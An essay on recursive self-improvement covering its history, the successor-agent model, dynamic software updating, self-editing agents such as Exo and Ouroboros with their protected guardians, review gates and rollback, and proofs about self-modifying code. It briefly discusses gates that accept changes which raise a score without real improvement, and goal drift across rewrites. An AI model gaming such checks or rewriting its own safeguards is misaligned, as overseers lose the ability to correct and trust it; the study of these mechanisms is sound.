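# Recursive self-improvement: the conceptual obstacles to an AI rewriting its own running code

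## What recursive self-improvement means

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own program, including the part that makes improvements, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. It is a special case of self-modification, which is any change a program makes to its own code, parameters or goals. Self-modification by itself is old and fairly common. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to evade detection without changing what they do.

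According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading AI companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model development, while others apply it only to a fully autonomous loop. Those definitions differ on how much of the work people still do, whereas the definition above depends on which part of the system changes.

### What a program can change about itself

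Suppose a chess program adjusts itself between games. It has a store of past games, numerical values for the pieces, code that searches for moves, a routine that alters the rest of the program after a run of losses, and the goal of winning. An adjustment can change any of these.

| What changes | In the chess program | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | It stores the game it just lost | Usually not |
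| Parameters | It raises the value of a knight from 3 to 3.2 | Only if the same parameters shape later changes |
| Ordinary code | It swaps its move search for a faster one | Only if the altering routine relies on that search |
| The code that makes changes | It swaps its altering routine for one that finds good weights in fewer games | Yes, if the new routine really is better |
| Goals | It starts playing for captured pieces instead of wins | It changes what "improvement" means from then on |

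The boundary between self-modification and ordinary changes to data is the least clear. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) put a draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* online, one reader objected that any agent that takes in information is already modifying itself. Another answered with the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which has a fixed table of rules and a tape for memory. A calculator that stores 0.7734 changes its memory but not its rules, so it treats that number as it would any other. This distinction is harder to apply to a universal Turing machine, which reads another machine's rules from its own tape, where the data is also stored.

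On any general-purpose computer, stored data can act as instructions, and a system built on a language model is an extreme case. A line in its memory file such as "run the old tests before editing a tool" is stored as data, but the system can follow it as a rule. So the useful test for recursion is whether the changed item affects how the system makes its next change. Each change involves a proposer, which suggests a rewrite, and a gate, which accepts or rejects it. A change to either can be recursive, whether it is made in code, in parameters or in a note in a file.

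Changing a goal raises a different problem. If the chess program now counts captured pieces, and its gate uses that count, the change has certainly reached the improving part. But the change was probably a mistake by the standard that applied when the program made it.

Yampolskiy classifies self-modification by its result. Plain modification leaves the algorithm unchanged, as with the viruses. Weak self-improvement tunes a system against a well-understood measure, while strong, or recursive, self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself. On this account, buying more memory does not count as recursive, but engineering a faster kind of memory would. Self-reproduction does not count either. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus reports that a coding agent can implement itself from a written specification, much as a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to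 run) can compile its own source. This is a milestone, but the copy need not be any better than the original.

### From Good's machine to seed AI

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He did not require the machine to change its own program. Marvin Minsky came closer to that idea a year later, when he wrote of programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy.

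*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term. Yudkowsky used it early and carefully in *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007), which describes a "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. The chapter splits any improving process into an improver and the material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the material builds on itself. Human culture is the main example, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brains doing the work have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the material feed directly back into the improver's intelligence.

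Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI yields benefits only once it has some intelligence to apply, and he expected human programmers to account for nearly all of the progress in its early stages. He also declined to infer an exponential curve from the history of culture, because the improver stayed constant throughout that history. In a 2006 mailing-list message, he said that he had written the text in 2002, before its publication, and that many of his opinions had changed since.

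### A rewrite as the building of a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff model self-modification as an agent deciding whether to approve the construction of another agent that is highly similar to itself and has similar goals. In this model, an agent rewrites itself by building a successor that takes its place. If the successor would approve a successor of its own on the same grounds, and so on without end, the design "tiles", like a repeating pattern on a floor.

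The argument for treating self-modification like any other action is that an agent seems to face the same decision whether it edits its own planning code or installs the edited version on a second machine and switches itself off. In both cases it has to predict what the edited program will do and judge whether that program would serve its present goals better than the current one. The prediction does not depend on which machine runs the program. The principles the agent uses to judge its effects on the world should therefore also cover its effects on its own future, and a theory of self-modification needs no separate notion of a self.

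In his announcement of the draft, Yudkowsky argues that a self-modifying AI should not run an independent risk of catastrophe at each step. These risks compound over a chain of rewrites. If each one has an independent 1% chance of ruining the system, the chance of surviving 100 rewrites is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

The successor picture leaves out the switch from the old program to the new one. It treats the successor as a finished program that starts from the beginning, but a program that edits itself while running has work in progress. The chess program may be twelve moves deep in a search, with partial results stored in memory in the old search code's layout, when it switches to new search code that requires a different layout. The code that carries out the replacement may be part of what it replaces. An edit in place can also destroy the old version before anything has compared it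 with the new one.

Yampolskiy notes that after enough generations of small edits, little of the original source code may remain, and he asks what "self" then refers to. He suggests reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" and treating the system as one that tries to make a different, better system with the same goals. This is close to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's view.

### What present systems change

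Most self-improving systems of 2026 do not rewrite the language model at their core. They keep its weights fixed (the weights are the numbers that training sets) and edit the scaffold, the ordinary code around the model: prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The fullest recent account covers robotics. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey from November 2026, review AI systems that control real or simulated robots. They describe one cycle of improvement as

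$$x_{k+1} = \mathcal{U}_{\Phi_k}(x_k;\, \xi_k), \qquad \text{kept only if } J(x_{k+1}) \ge J(x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is whichever part changes in cycle $k$, $\xi_k$ is the system's experience so far, and $J$ is its success rate on later tasks that played no role in forming the change. $\Phi_k$ is the improvement process, which contains both the proposer and the gate. The condition is mild, since a change that leaves the score unchanged passes. An update is recursive when it changes $\Phi_k$ itself. The survey sets a harder requirement for demonstrating recursive self-improvement: the changed process must produce a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old process would have.

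Large gains are possible without a better method of improving. In SimplEvo, one system that the survey covers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote itself a memory of a task from one demonstration and refined a set of lessons after each training episode. Its success rate on the EBench benchmark rose from 46.7% to 81.7%, with no change to the weights. Another system, PEAR, does change the weights. It trains a 27-billion-parameter model on the model's own attempts in simulation, and success on a set of robot tasks rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

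Dong and colleagues compare 29 systems that revise memory, tools or control code, and mark only seven as making a recursive update. Six of the seven change how the system proposes later edits, for instance by keeping guidance about past repairs, and one changes the evaluator that scores candidate programs. A system's name doesn't reliably show whether its updates are recursive. EmbodiedRSI makes a recursive update, while the nearly identically titled EmbodiRSI trains a robot's control policy under a fixed procedure. Eight of the 29 systems keep changes without any acceptance test, and four more require only that the changed code runs.

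None of the seven passes the harder test, because no system in the survey compares a changed improvement process with a frozen copy given the same starting point and budget. The evidence from robotics therefore shows that changes reach the part of the system that makes improvements, but not whether they make that part better at improving things. There is little basis for applying the count of seven in 29 to AI systems that work only in software, where edits are easier to try.

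The large laboratories take another approach, using current models to help build the next ones, weights included. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This fits the successor picture almost literally, since staff and models together produce and use a separate set of weights rather than turning the old model into the new one. Yampolskiy would class it as indirect recursive improvement, because people remain in the loop. In the terms above, the proposer is increasingly a model improved in the last round, while people still supervise the result.

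### Some logic and decision theory

Several of the obstacles to recursive self-improvement are theorems, or lean on theorems, and they need a small vocabulary.

A *formal theory* is a set of axioms, which are starting assumptions written in an exact notation, and fixed rules for deriving further statements. For example, a small theory of addition has the two axioms $x + 0 = x$ and $x + S(y) = S(x + y)$, where $S$ means "the number after". A *proof* is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. In this notation, 1 is $S(0)$ and 2 is $S(S(0))$, so proving that 1 + 1 = 2 means proving that $S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0))$. The second axiom gives $S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0)$, and the first reduces $S(0) + 0$ to $S(0)$, which leaves $S(S(0))$. A simple program can check such a list line by line, which is much of the appeal of requiring a proof before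 an AI rewrites its own code.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Ordinary arithmetic with the extra axiom "1 + 1 = 3" is inconsistent, since it proves both that 1 + 1 is 3 and that it is not. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an agent with an inconsistent theory could prove any rewrite to be an improvement.

*Soundness* is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose a theory about a computer contains the axiom "the disk never fills up" and nothing that conflicts with it. The theory is consistent, but it can prove that a rewrite is safe even if the rewrite will crash the machine when the disk fills up. "Sound" has a separate meaning for gates. A gate is sound if every change it accepts is an improvement, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

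A yes-or-no question about a family of cases is *undecidable* if no single program can answer it correctly in every case, though particular cases may still be easy. One example is whether two programs produce the same output on every input, which a cautious engineer would like to know about an old sorting routine and its replacement.

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which is called the *halting problem*. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer the question correctly for every program and input. If some program $H$ could, we could write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own text, then loops forever if $H$ predicts a stop and stops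 if $H$ predicts a loop. $H$ would be wrong about $D$ whichever it predicted.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A delivery agent might assign 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 6 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the agent's current code delivers half its parcels on time and half late, its expected utility is 8 per parcel. A rewrite that delivers 90% on time and loses 10% has an expected utility of 9, so the agent should accept it. If the utility function instead assigned −20 to a lost parcel, the same rewrite would have an expected utility of only 7, and the agent should keep its current code.

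### The questions

An AI that rewrites its own running code faces several conceptual obstacles. It may be unable to safely replace code while executing it, and neither the AI nor anyone else may be able to prove anything about code that could change before the next instruction. The check that approves rewrites may accept changes that raise the score without improving the program. An agent that requires a proof before every rewrite will miss some improvements, and it may be unable to trust a successor that reasons as well as it does. The successor may also have different goals. Working systems mostly rely on tests where the theory calls for proofs, which may remove some of these difficulties but bring others back in another form. Even if every rewrite goes well, each improvement could make the next one easier or harder to find.

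## Changing a program while it is running

Telephone exchanges, payment systems and air-traffic control cannot easily shut down for an upgrade. Engineers therefore developed *dynamic software updating*, the practice of changing a program's code and data while it runs. Ericsson's programming language Erlang supports it for telephone equipment, and the tool Ksplice applies security patches to a running Linux system. Installing a correct new version can still crash these programs, even though they are far simpler than an AI agent and people write and check their patches.

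### Two correct versions and a crash

*A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions*, by Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues, contains the standard illustration, which uses two functions (named blocks of code that other code can call). In the old version, `foo` takes two numbers and returns their sum, and `bar` sets a variable `z` to 0, calls `foo(z, 5)` and stores the result in `z`. In the new version, `bar` passes `foo` the memory address of `z`, and `foo` adds 5 to the number stored there. Both versions leave `z` at 5.

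Suppose the update arrives just after `bar` has started. In many updating systems, a function already running finishes executing its old code, while every later call goes to the newest version. The old `bar` therefore calls the new `foo` and passes it the number 0. The new `foo` treats 0 as a memory address and tries to use what is stored there, which crashes the program. Testing either version alone would not reveal the crash, because neither contains both the old `bar` and the new `foo`.

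A type checker, which compares the kind of value a call passes with the kind the function accepts, could at least detect that mismatch. Cazzola and Jalili's *Dodging Unsafe Update Points in Java Dynamic Software Updating Systems* describes a Java example that it would miss. A function `action` calls `initialize` and then `readFile`. The update moves the setup of a file object from `readFile` to `initialize`, so that the new `readFile` only reads from the object. If the update happens between the two calls, the old `initialize` has already finished without setting up the object, and the new `readFile` crashes. Every call passes the right kind of value, and `action` itself is the same in both versions.

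Stored data can cause the same trouble as unfinished calls. If a new version of a server adds a field to each request, requests already in its queue won't have it. The chess program that changes its search code twelve moves deep has both problems, because its old calls are unfinished and its partial results are in the old layout.

### What a valid update is

*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) defines an update as valid if the run eventually reaches a state, after the change, that the new version could have reached from a fresh start. By this definition, an update between the start of `bar` and its call to `foo` is invalid, but an update just after `foo` has returned is valid, because `z` is already 5 and the rest of `bar` is the same in both versions. Validity therefore depends on when the update happens as well as on the two programs.

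Gupta and colleagues also proved that validity is undecidable in general. For any program $M$, we can write an old version that runs $M$, discards $M$'s working data if $M$ stops, and then calls a function `serve`. The new version doesn't contain $M$ and goes straight to `serve`. If we install the new version while $M$ is running and $M$ later stops, the next call reaches the new `serve`, so the update is valid. If $M$ never stops, the run stays in old code forever, so the update is invalid. A procedure that could judge every update would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

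The theorem concerns arbitrary programs and updates, and Gupta and colleagues went on to find conditions that guarantee validity for one class of programming language. In practice, Hayden and colleagues write, any fully automatic check on the timing of updates must allow some incorrect updates, refuse some correct ones, or both.

It is less clear that this definition is the right one. In *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012) test it on vsftpd, a file server whose version 1.1.2 introduced a limit on connections from a single machine. Suppose one machine is already over the limit when the server is updated, and it keeps its connections open indefinitely. The updated server never reaches a state that a fresh start could produce, so the update is invalid even though the operators want to keep those connections, whereas an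 update that disconnected every user would be valid.

The word "eventually" also allows an update to count as valid even if the program makes errors during the switch. Cazzola and Jalili warn that a program running a mixture of old and new code may send out wrong data that nobody can take back. For example, a payment server could pay a bill twice during the switch, and the update would still count as valid if the server then settled into a state that the new version could have reached with a customer who really owed two payments.

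Hayden and colleagues argue against looking for one definition of a correct update that fits every program. They ask programmers to specify what the program's clients should observe. For a database, a specification might require that looking up a stored value return the same value after any other operations, whether or not an update came in between. Other specifications cover features that exist only after the update, or old features that clients reach through a changed interface. For vsftpd, the programmer can state which connections should survive.

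This seems the better standard, since people update a running program, rather than restarting it, to avoid disturbing its users. But it covers only the behaviour someone thought to write down. Writing that behaviour down is manageable for a database with a few dozen commands, but it will be much harder for an AI agent whose users make requests in ordinary language.

### Choosing the moment and converting the data

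Most updating systems try to wait for a safe moment. The stricter of the two common rules, *activeness safety*, forbids an update while any function it changes is still running or waiting for another function to return. The looser rule, *con-freeness safety*, allows such functions to change if their remaining old code will not use anything whose type has changed. The rules apply to the two examples above as follows.

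| Moment of the update | Result | Activeness safety | Con-freeness safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before `bar` starts | Works | Allows | Allows |
| In `bar`, before it calls `foo` | Crash | Refuses | Refuses |
| In `bar`, after `foo` returns | Works | Refuses | Allows |
| In `action`, between its two calls | Crash | Allows | Allows |

To see how often such cases arise, Hayden and colleagues tested three years of updates to vsftpd and to OpenSSH, a program for remote login. They ran each program's test suite repeatedly, applying the update at a different point each time. Without any safety rule, 15% of the 9.8 million runs failed. Con-freeness prevented about 97% of these 1.48 million failures, and activeness prevented more than 99%. However, con-freeness also refused 24% of the update points at which the tests would have passed, and activeness refused 38%.

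A few update points that the researchers chose by hand, inside the servers' main loops, produced no failures. A server pauses there after finishing one request and before starting the next. In *Formalizing Dynamic Software Updating*, Bierman, Hicks and colleagues (2003) put the update at the same place in their model of a web server, so that no computation is incomplete when the new code arrives. An agent built on a language model has a similar pause between actions. Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than a proof of validity, but in these tests a programmer's knowledge of where a program pauses prevented more failures than either automatic rule.

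Waiting for a pause solves the problem of unfinished calls but not of old data. Bierman and colleagues describe two options for a server with a queue of old-format requests. The server can convert each request to the new format, or finish the old requests with the old code and use the new code only for new ones. Finishing the old requests first is simpler when the new format needs information they don't contain, but both versions must stay loaded until the queue is empty.

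Conversion code is often short. Hayden and colleagues wrote six updates between successive releases of Redis, a widely used database. Four of them needed conversion code, often just to fill in a new field. But conversion code is new code that runs once, on live data, and it can have bugs. In a smaller test program, the researchers accidentally wrote a conversion that could have crashed while removing duplicate entries.

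A verification tool caught that bug using a method that merges the old and new versions into one program. The merged program contains both sets of functions and a flag that records whether the update has happened. Each call from old code checks the flag and goes to the old or new function accordingly. At every permitted update point, the merged program arbitrarily chooses whether to update, so a tool that examines every choice also examines every possible timing. Hayden and colleagues proved that the merged program is correct exactly when the program with its live update is correct, so ordinary tools can check the update.

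On average, checking a merged program took about four times as long as checking a single version. The worst case was 6.4 times for Otter, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, and 8.3 times for Thor, which attempts a full proof. Thor could not handle Redis, which has roughly 12,000 lines of code. The method also covers only programs that do one thing at a time and whose code changes only at marked points, a restriction that logics for self-modifying machine code drop.

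A self-editing agent would have to repeat this work for every patch it wrote. The check would also cover only its ordinary code. Otter and Thor could not derive from the text of the scaffold how the language model would respond to a changed prompt.

The oldest method is to stop the program, install the new version and start again. A restart clears every unfinished call, so an old `bar` can never run alongside a new `foo`. It also loses everything the program did not save, which is why the operators of telephone exchanges wanted another method.

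### When the updater is part of the update

In ordinary dynamic updating, the system that loads a patch is separate from the program it patches. An AI that rewrites itself may also rewrite its own updater. If the chess program installs a faulty altering routine, it has broken the tool it would need for the repair. The new routine may run normally and fail only when it tries to install the next change, and the program then can't replace it.

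In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) call this "fate-sharing" between the agent and its updater. In their system, the language model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can rewrite the scaffold around the model during a task, including its method for deciding what to improve. The agent edits the scaffold's files with its ordinary tools, then asks a separate program, the *guardian*, to install the result. The guardian checks the proposed scaffold and switches to it only if it passes. Otherwise, the old scaffold continues the task.

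The agent cannot edit the guardian or erase the record of its own past messages and actions. Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that if the first scaffold has a property and the guardian accepts only scaffolds that have it, then every scaffold has that property when it is installed.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the check, and by default Exo checks only that the new code builds. The new version in the `foo` and `bar` example would pass, and so would a scaffold that builds and then hangs. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that recovering from a hang requires some independent authority that can stop the scaffold and start a fallback.

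Even with this minimal check, replacement in the middle of a task can work. In one long combat task in an online role-playing game, Exo's agent edited its own scaffold sixteen times and still reached its goal. Model use cost $3.71, compared with $7.26 for OpenAI's coding agent Codex using the same model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the saving is uncertain.

Ouroboros, another self-editing agent, relies on restarts. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe how it installs a change to its own code:

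1. The agent edits its code in a repository, a store that keeps every earlier version.
2. Automatic checks run, and the system takes a fingerprint of the proposed change, a short code that would differ if the change did.
3. A panel of language models reviews the change.
4. The system takes the fingerprint again and abandons the change if anything has altered since the review.
5. The accepted version becomes the code that runs later tasks.

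A launcher and supervisor outside the repository start and stop the agent. Razzhigaev's project page for the original *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a restart command that saves the agent's state, kills its worker processes and relaunches it. The page also describes a separate stable branch of the code to fall back on after a crash. Returning to an earlier reviewed version does not need a new review, which is sensible because a broken agent might be unable to arrange one.

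The longest public run of Ouroboros, an agent called Hope, accumulated 1,085 commits (saved changes) to its own code in 161 days, and the agent wrote about 94% of them. Review blocked 63.5% of recent attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many accepted changes later needed a rollback, so these figures show that the process can continue for months, but not how often it installs broken changes.

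Both systems avoid fate-sharing by keeping an installer that the agent cannot rewrite, so neither can rewrite all of itself. Exo's core, which includes the protected parts, has about 20,000 lines of code, while the editable scaffold starts at about 1,000. If the guardian has a bug, people have to fix it. Recursive self-improvement is still possible because the agent can change how it finds and designs improvements.

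### What a restart leaves behind

A restarted agent runs only new code, but it usually loads old memories. Joi Lab's *Ouroboros* for desktop computers stores code in one directory and memories, logs and task state in another, so changing the code leaves the rest in place. Keeping old memories brings back a version of the `foo` and `bar` problem. Suppose the agent has a note in memory to call its search tool with a file's name, but the new search tool takes a file number. The note is then like old code that calls a new function, and no type checker will examine it.

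Razzhigaev and colleagues saw related failures. In tests of learning over a series of tasks, the agent's stored lessons became outdated when the data format changed, and it sometimes retrieved lessons from the wrong subject. In another case, resetting a virtual machine (a simulated computer) gave it a new network address, but part of the agent kept the old one. Because several runs were going on in parallel, some could then act on the wrong machine. The developers fixed this by publishing and checking the address after every reset. The same remedy would suit an agent's own restart, since anything it saved about the outside world may be out of date by then.

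Commitments are easier to lose. An agent might promise to send a user a report on Friday and record the promise in a task list. If the new version reads its tasks from a different file, the restart succeeds and the new code passes every test, but the agent never sends the report. Keeping a complete history only partly solves this. Exo never deletes its record, but the editable scaffold determines which parts the model sees. During the combat task, the agent changed its scaffold to show the model summaries of only four earlier turns and left older strategy in stored memory. A change like this could also hide a promise from the model, even though the promise is still in the record.

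Resuming an unfinished task after a restart can be unsafe. If the agent sent a payment but stopped before recording it, it may send the payment again. If the task caused the crash, it may cause another. When the owner orders a restart, the desktop version of Ouroboros sets a one-time flag that prevents automatic resumption, leaving the decision to a person.

These cases also count against using a fresh start as the standard for updates. A restarted agent with old memories may be in a state that the new version could never have reached on its own, for example because it remembers a tool the new version never had. By Gupta's definition, the restart might never become valid, yet most users would want the agent to keep its memory. Hayden and colleagues' approach fits better because a specification can explicitly require a promise made before the restart to hold after it.

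Rolling back a bad change has similar limits. Suppose a database update lets two departments each store their own value under the same name. If both do so and the operators then return to the old version, which has one slot per name, one value must be discarded. Rolling back can also require information that the update destroyed. If a rewrite replaces a 30-second timeout with a 60-second one, the agent can restore the old value only if it saved it first.

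*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of undoing fails. For each of 600 tasks, the researchers had a language model write a change to an agent's scaffold and instructions for reversing it, then tried both from many starting states. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent's abilities, 197, or 41%, failed the undo test. Most of these failures came from the limited set of undo commands available to the model. A program with privileged access to the correct states could reverse only 48 of the 197 with those commands, but 191 with a larger set that also covered files, network connections and the order of processing steps.

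The 41% may not carry over to working agents, because the scaffolds were simulated and the model could not choose a different change that would have been easier to undo. The result still suggests that restoring an earlier version of the code, as Ouroboros does after a crash, will often be only part of a rollback. For example, if the faulty version has already emailed a customer, the restored version can only send a correction. Exo can restore the scaffold and the agent's working files separately, but Krentsel and colleagues note that neither operation reverses effects outside the system.

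## Whether a program that can rewrite itself can be reasoned about

An ordinary proof about a program assumes that the program's text stays fixed. In *Hoare logic*, the standard method for such proofs, each step has the form $\{p\}\ c\ \{q\}$: if condition $p$ holds before the code $c$ runs, condition $q$ holds afterwards. For example, if $x$ is 3 before the line `x := x + 1`, then $x$ is 4 after it. Now suppose that an earlier line changes this one:

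```
1:  replace line 2 with "x := x + 10"
2:  x := x + 1
```

Someone who trusted the printed text would prove that the program raises $x$ by 1, but it raises $x$ by 10.

Larger proofs also rely on replacing one piece of code with an equivalent piece. If a compiler turns `v + v` into `2 * v`, nobody has to check the rest of the program again. Ideally, the same would be true when the chess program replaces its move search with a faster one that picks the same moves. But even this kind of replacement may be unsafe if a program can read its own code.

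### Languages that expose their own rules

Computer scientists have studied these problems since the 1980s in *reflective* languages, which let a running program inspect or change the rules by which it runs. An *interpreter*, a program that reads and carries out another program's text, sets these rules. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) analyses Brian Cantwell Smith's language 3-Lisp, in which one interpreter runs the user's program, a second runs the first, and so on up an infinite tower. The user's program can use the tower to inspect the state of its own computation, including what remains to be done.

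The language Black goes further and lets a program replace parts of the interpreter above it. *Duplication and Partial Evaluation* (Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa, 1996) describes a command that runs code one level up, where the interpreter's functions are ordinary variables. *Reflection in Direct Style* (Asai, 2011) shows a session with it. The user enters `(* 2 (+ 1 4))`, which means 2 × (1 + 4), and gets 10. The user then replaces `base-eval`, the function that evaluates every expression, with a version that prints each expression before evaluating it. The same expression still gives 10, but Black first prints seven lines, one for each part of the calculation.

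That change is harmless, but nothing in Black distinguishes it from a harmful one. In *lean-green*, a model of Black by the Harvard computer scientist Nada Amin, a program can replace the function that applies operators with one that always returns 0. Any earlier proof that relied on `(+ 1 2)` returning 3 then no longer applies to the running program.

Even Black keeps some parts fixed. No computer can run an infinite tower of interpreters, so Black creates levels on demand and runs its built-in interpreter functions as compiled code. A program can replace one of these functions but cannot change how the built-in version works.

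### Wand's theorem

Reading code causes trouble even if nothing ever changes it. Wand (1998), in *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial*, proved this for a small model language with *fexprs*, functions that receive the text of their input instead of its value. Two pieces of code $T_1$ and $T_2$ are *contextually equivalent* if swapping one for the other never changes the result of any program that contains them:

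$$T_1 \cong T_2 \quad\text{if, for every context } C \text{ and result } V,\quad C[T_1] \text{ gives } V \text{ exactly when } C[T_2] \text{ does.}$$

Here $C[T_1]$ is a program with a gap, $C$, and $T_1$ in the gap. In most languages `(+ 1 2)` and `3` are equivalent in this sense. Now add a fexpr called `size` that counts the symbols in its input:

```
(size (+ 1 2))    gives 3
(size 3)          gives 1
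```

The two pieces of code have the same value, but a program containing `size` can distinguish them. Other fexprs can detect any other difference in the text. Wand's theorem is that two pieces of code are then equivalent only if they are identical up to renaming variables. The function that takes $x$ and returns $x + 1$ is still equivalent to the one that takes $y$ and returns $y + 1$, but almost every other useful equivalence disappears.

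A self-improving program has something like `size` built in, because its proposer reads code and decides what to change. Two search routines might pick the same moves in every position, yet the proposer may suggest different edits to each. If the proposer is a language model, even renaming a variable from `best_move` to `tmp2` may change the edits it suggests.

The theorem rules out only one shortcut, swapping equivalent code without checking the code around it, and some language designs restore much of that shortcut. One can still prove facts about a particular program, such as that `(size 3)` gives 1.

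Lisp's `quote`, an old design, marks a piece of text as data. DAY (2012), in *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, quotes the logician Albert Meyer, who thought `quote` "safe enough" because it takes effect before the program starts and a program cannot pass it to a function. A fexpr, by contrast, can turn code into readable text at any point while the program runs.

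*Explicit evaluation* (2013) develops another approach, which treats code as data unless something marks it to be run. Wand's language instead runs code unless something marks it as data. Source texts remain as distinguishable as Wand proved, so `size` can still tell `(+ 1 2)` from `3`. But the instructions "evaluate `(+ 1 2)`" and "evaluate `3`" are interchangeable wherever `+` has its usual meaning, because no surrounding code can stop a scheduled evaluation and read its text. For a self-editing agent, this suggests that replacing a routine with an equivalent one is safe wherever other code only runs it, but not where the proposer reads it.

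### Treating code as part of memory

Code that changes itself needs another remedy, which is to treat code as part of memory. In the two-line program above, the starting condition would include "location 2 holds `x := x + 1`". After line 1 runs, the condition becomes "location 2 holds `x := x + 10`". The proof of the second step starts from that condition and correctly shows that $x$ rises by 10.

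According to Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), R. Gerth was the first to propose this approach, in 1991, for a toy machine language, and doubted that it would scale. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg applied it to more realistic machine code in 2007. Their logic describes a program as blocks of code that may overlap in memory and may be absent at a given moment. Proving that a jump is safe requires showing that the right block is in place when the program jumps to it. They used the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks proofs, to verify many small examples, including some that generate code as they run. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* later automated part of the work with an analyser that derives memory-safety properties of self-modifying programs and is itself proved correct in Coq.

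Myreen took on a larger program, a *just-in-time compiler*, which translates another program into machine code and then runs the result. The target was x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers, and the input was a small language of eight instructions, such as "subtract" and "jump if the top two numbers are equal". Myreen verified two versions. One generates all the machine code before running any of it. The other generates code on demand and overwrites the code that called it:

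1. At each branch in the program, the compiler at first writes only a call to itself, along with the number of the instruction to go to next.
2. When the program first takes the branch, the call runs, and the compiler translates the code at the destination if it has not already done so.
3. The compiler overwrites the call with a direct jump to the translated code.
4. The program uses the direct jump from then on.

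The finished machine code depends on the input, because a branch that the program never takes keeps its original call to the compiler. A proof therefore can't describe just one fixed piece of code. Myreen instead proved an *invariant*, a condition that every step preserves, even if the code changes thousands of times during a run. Roughly, every instruction translated so far has matching machine code, and every branch contains either a correct call to the compiler or a jump to the right place.

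The processor creates another hazard because it keeps copies of instructions in a small, fast memory called the *instruction cache*. If a program overwrites an instruction in main memory, the processor may still run the old copy from the cache. Cai and colleagues' logic does not account for this. In Myreen's model, programs write to memory, the processor fetches instructions from the cache, and the cache copies from memory at unpredictable times. Code is then data that is safe to execute because the cache has no outdated copy of it. Intel tells programmers in its manual to jump after modifying code but is vague about which jumps are enough, so Myreen assumed only that one particular kind clears the cache.

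Myreen proved that the compiler always finishes with the correct result if the input program would finish and there is enough memory. The proof scripts took 1,231 lines for the simpler version and 2,550 for the on-demand version, on top of more than 8,000 lines reused from earlier work. On one calculation of a greatest common divisor, the simpler version's output ran in 0.13 seconds, matching an optimised C program.

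These proofs stay manageable partly because of the *frame rule*. If $\{p\}\ c\ \{q\}$ holds and $r$ describes a separate part of memory, then $r$ stays true while $c$ runs. A rewrite in one region therefore cannot invalidate a proof about another, which restores some of the convenience lost when equivalent code could no longer be freely swapped.

*Smocq* (Buzzetti, June 2026), a student competition entry, extends the method to programs that modify part of a single instruction, for instance by changing the number in "add 1" but not the "add". It works on real machine code and relies on only a small amount of trusted software. Buzzetti verified a toy example in detail but only sketched a proof for a realistic hot patcher, the same kind of tool as Ksplice.

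In Myreen's compiler, the part that writes code never changes. The invariant for the on-demand version requires the code generator to stay in memory. The proof therefore covers self-modification by a fixed code generator, but does not yet cover the recursive case, in which the generator itself is rewritten.

### A proof with every change

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a design that does reach it. Amin argues that reflective languages were hard to reason about because checking was impractical, and sees the same problem in Eurisko, a 1980s program whose rules of thumb produced new rules of thumb. Proof checkers have since become practical, and language models can now suggest changes along with proofs about them.

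The design has a proposer, a gate and a *substrate*, which is the system that changes, such as an interpreter. The proposer must supply evidence for each change, and the gate checks that evidence against a *policy*, the condition that every change must meet. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model. Nobody has to trust it, because if its proof is wrong, the gate rejects it and the substrate stays as it was.

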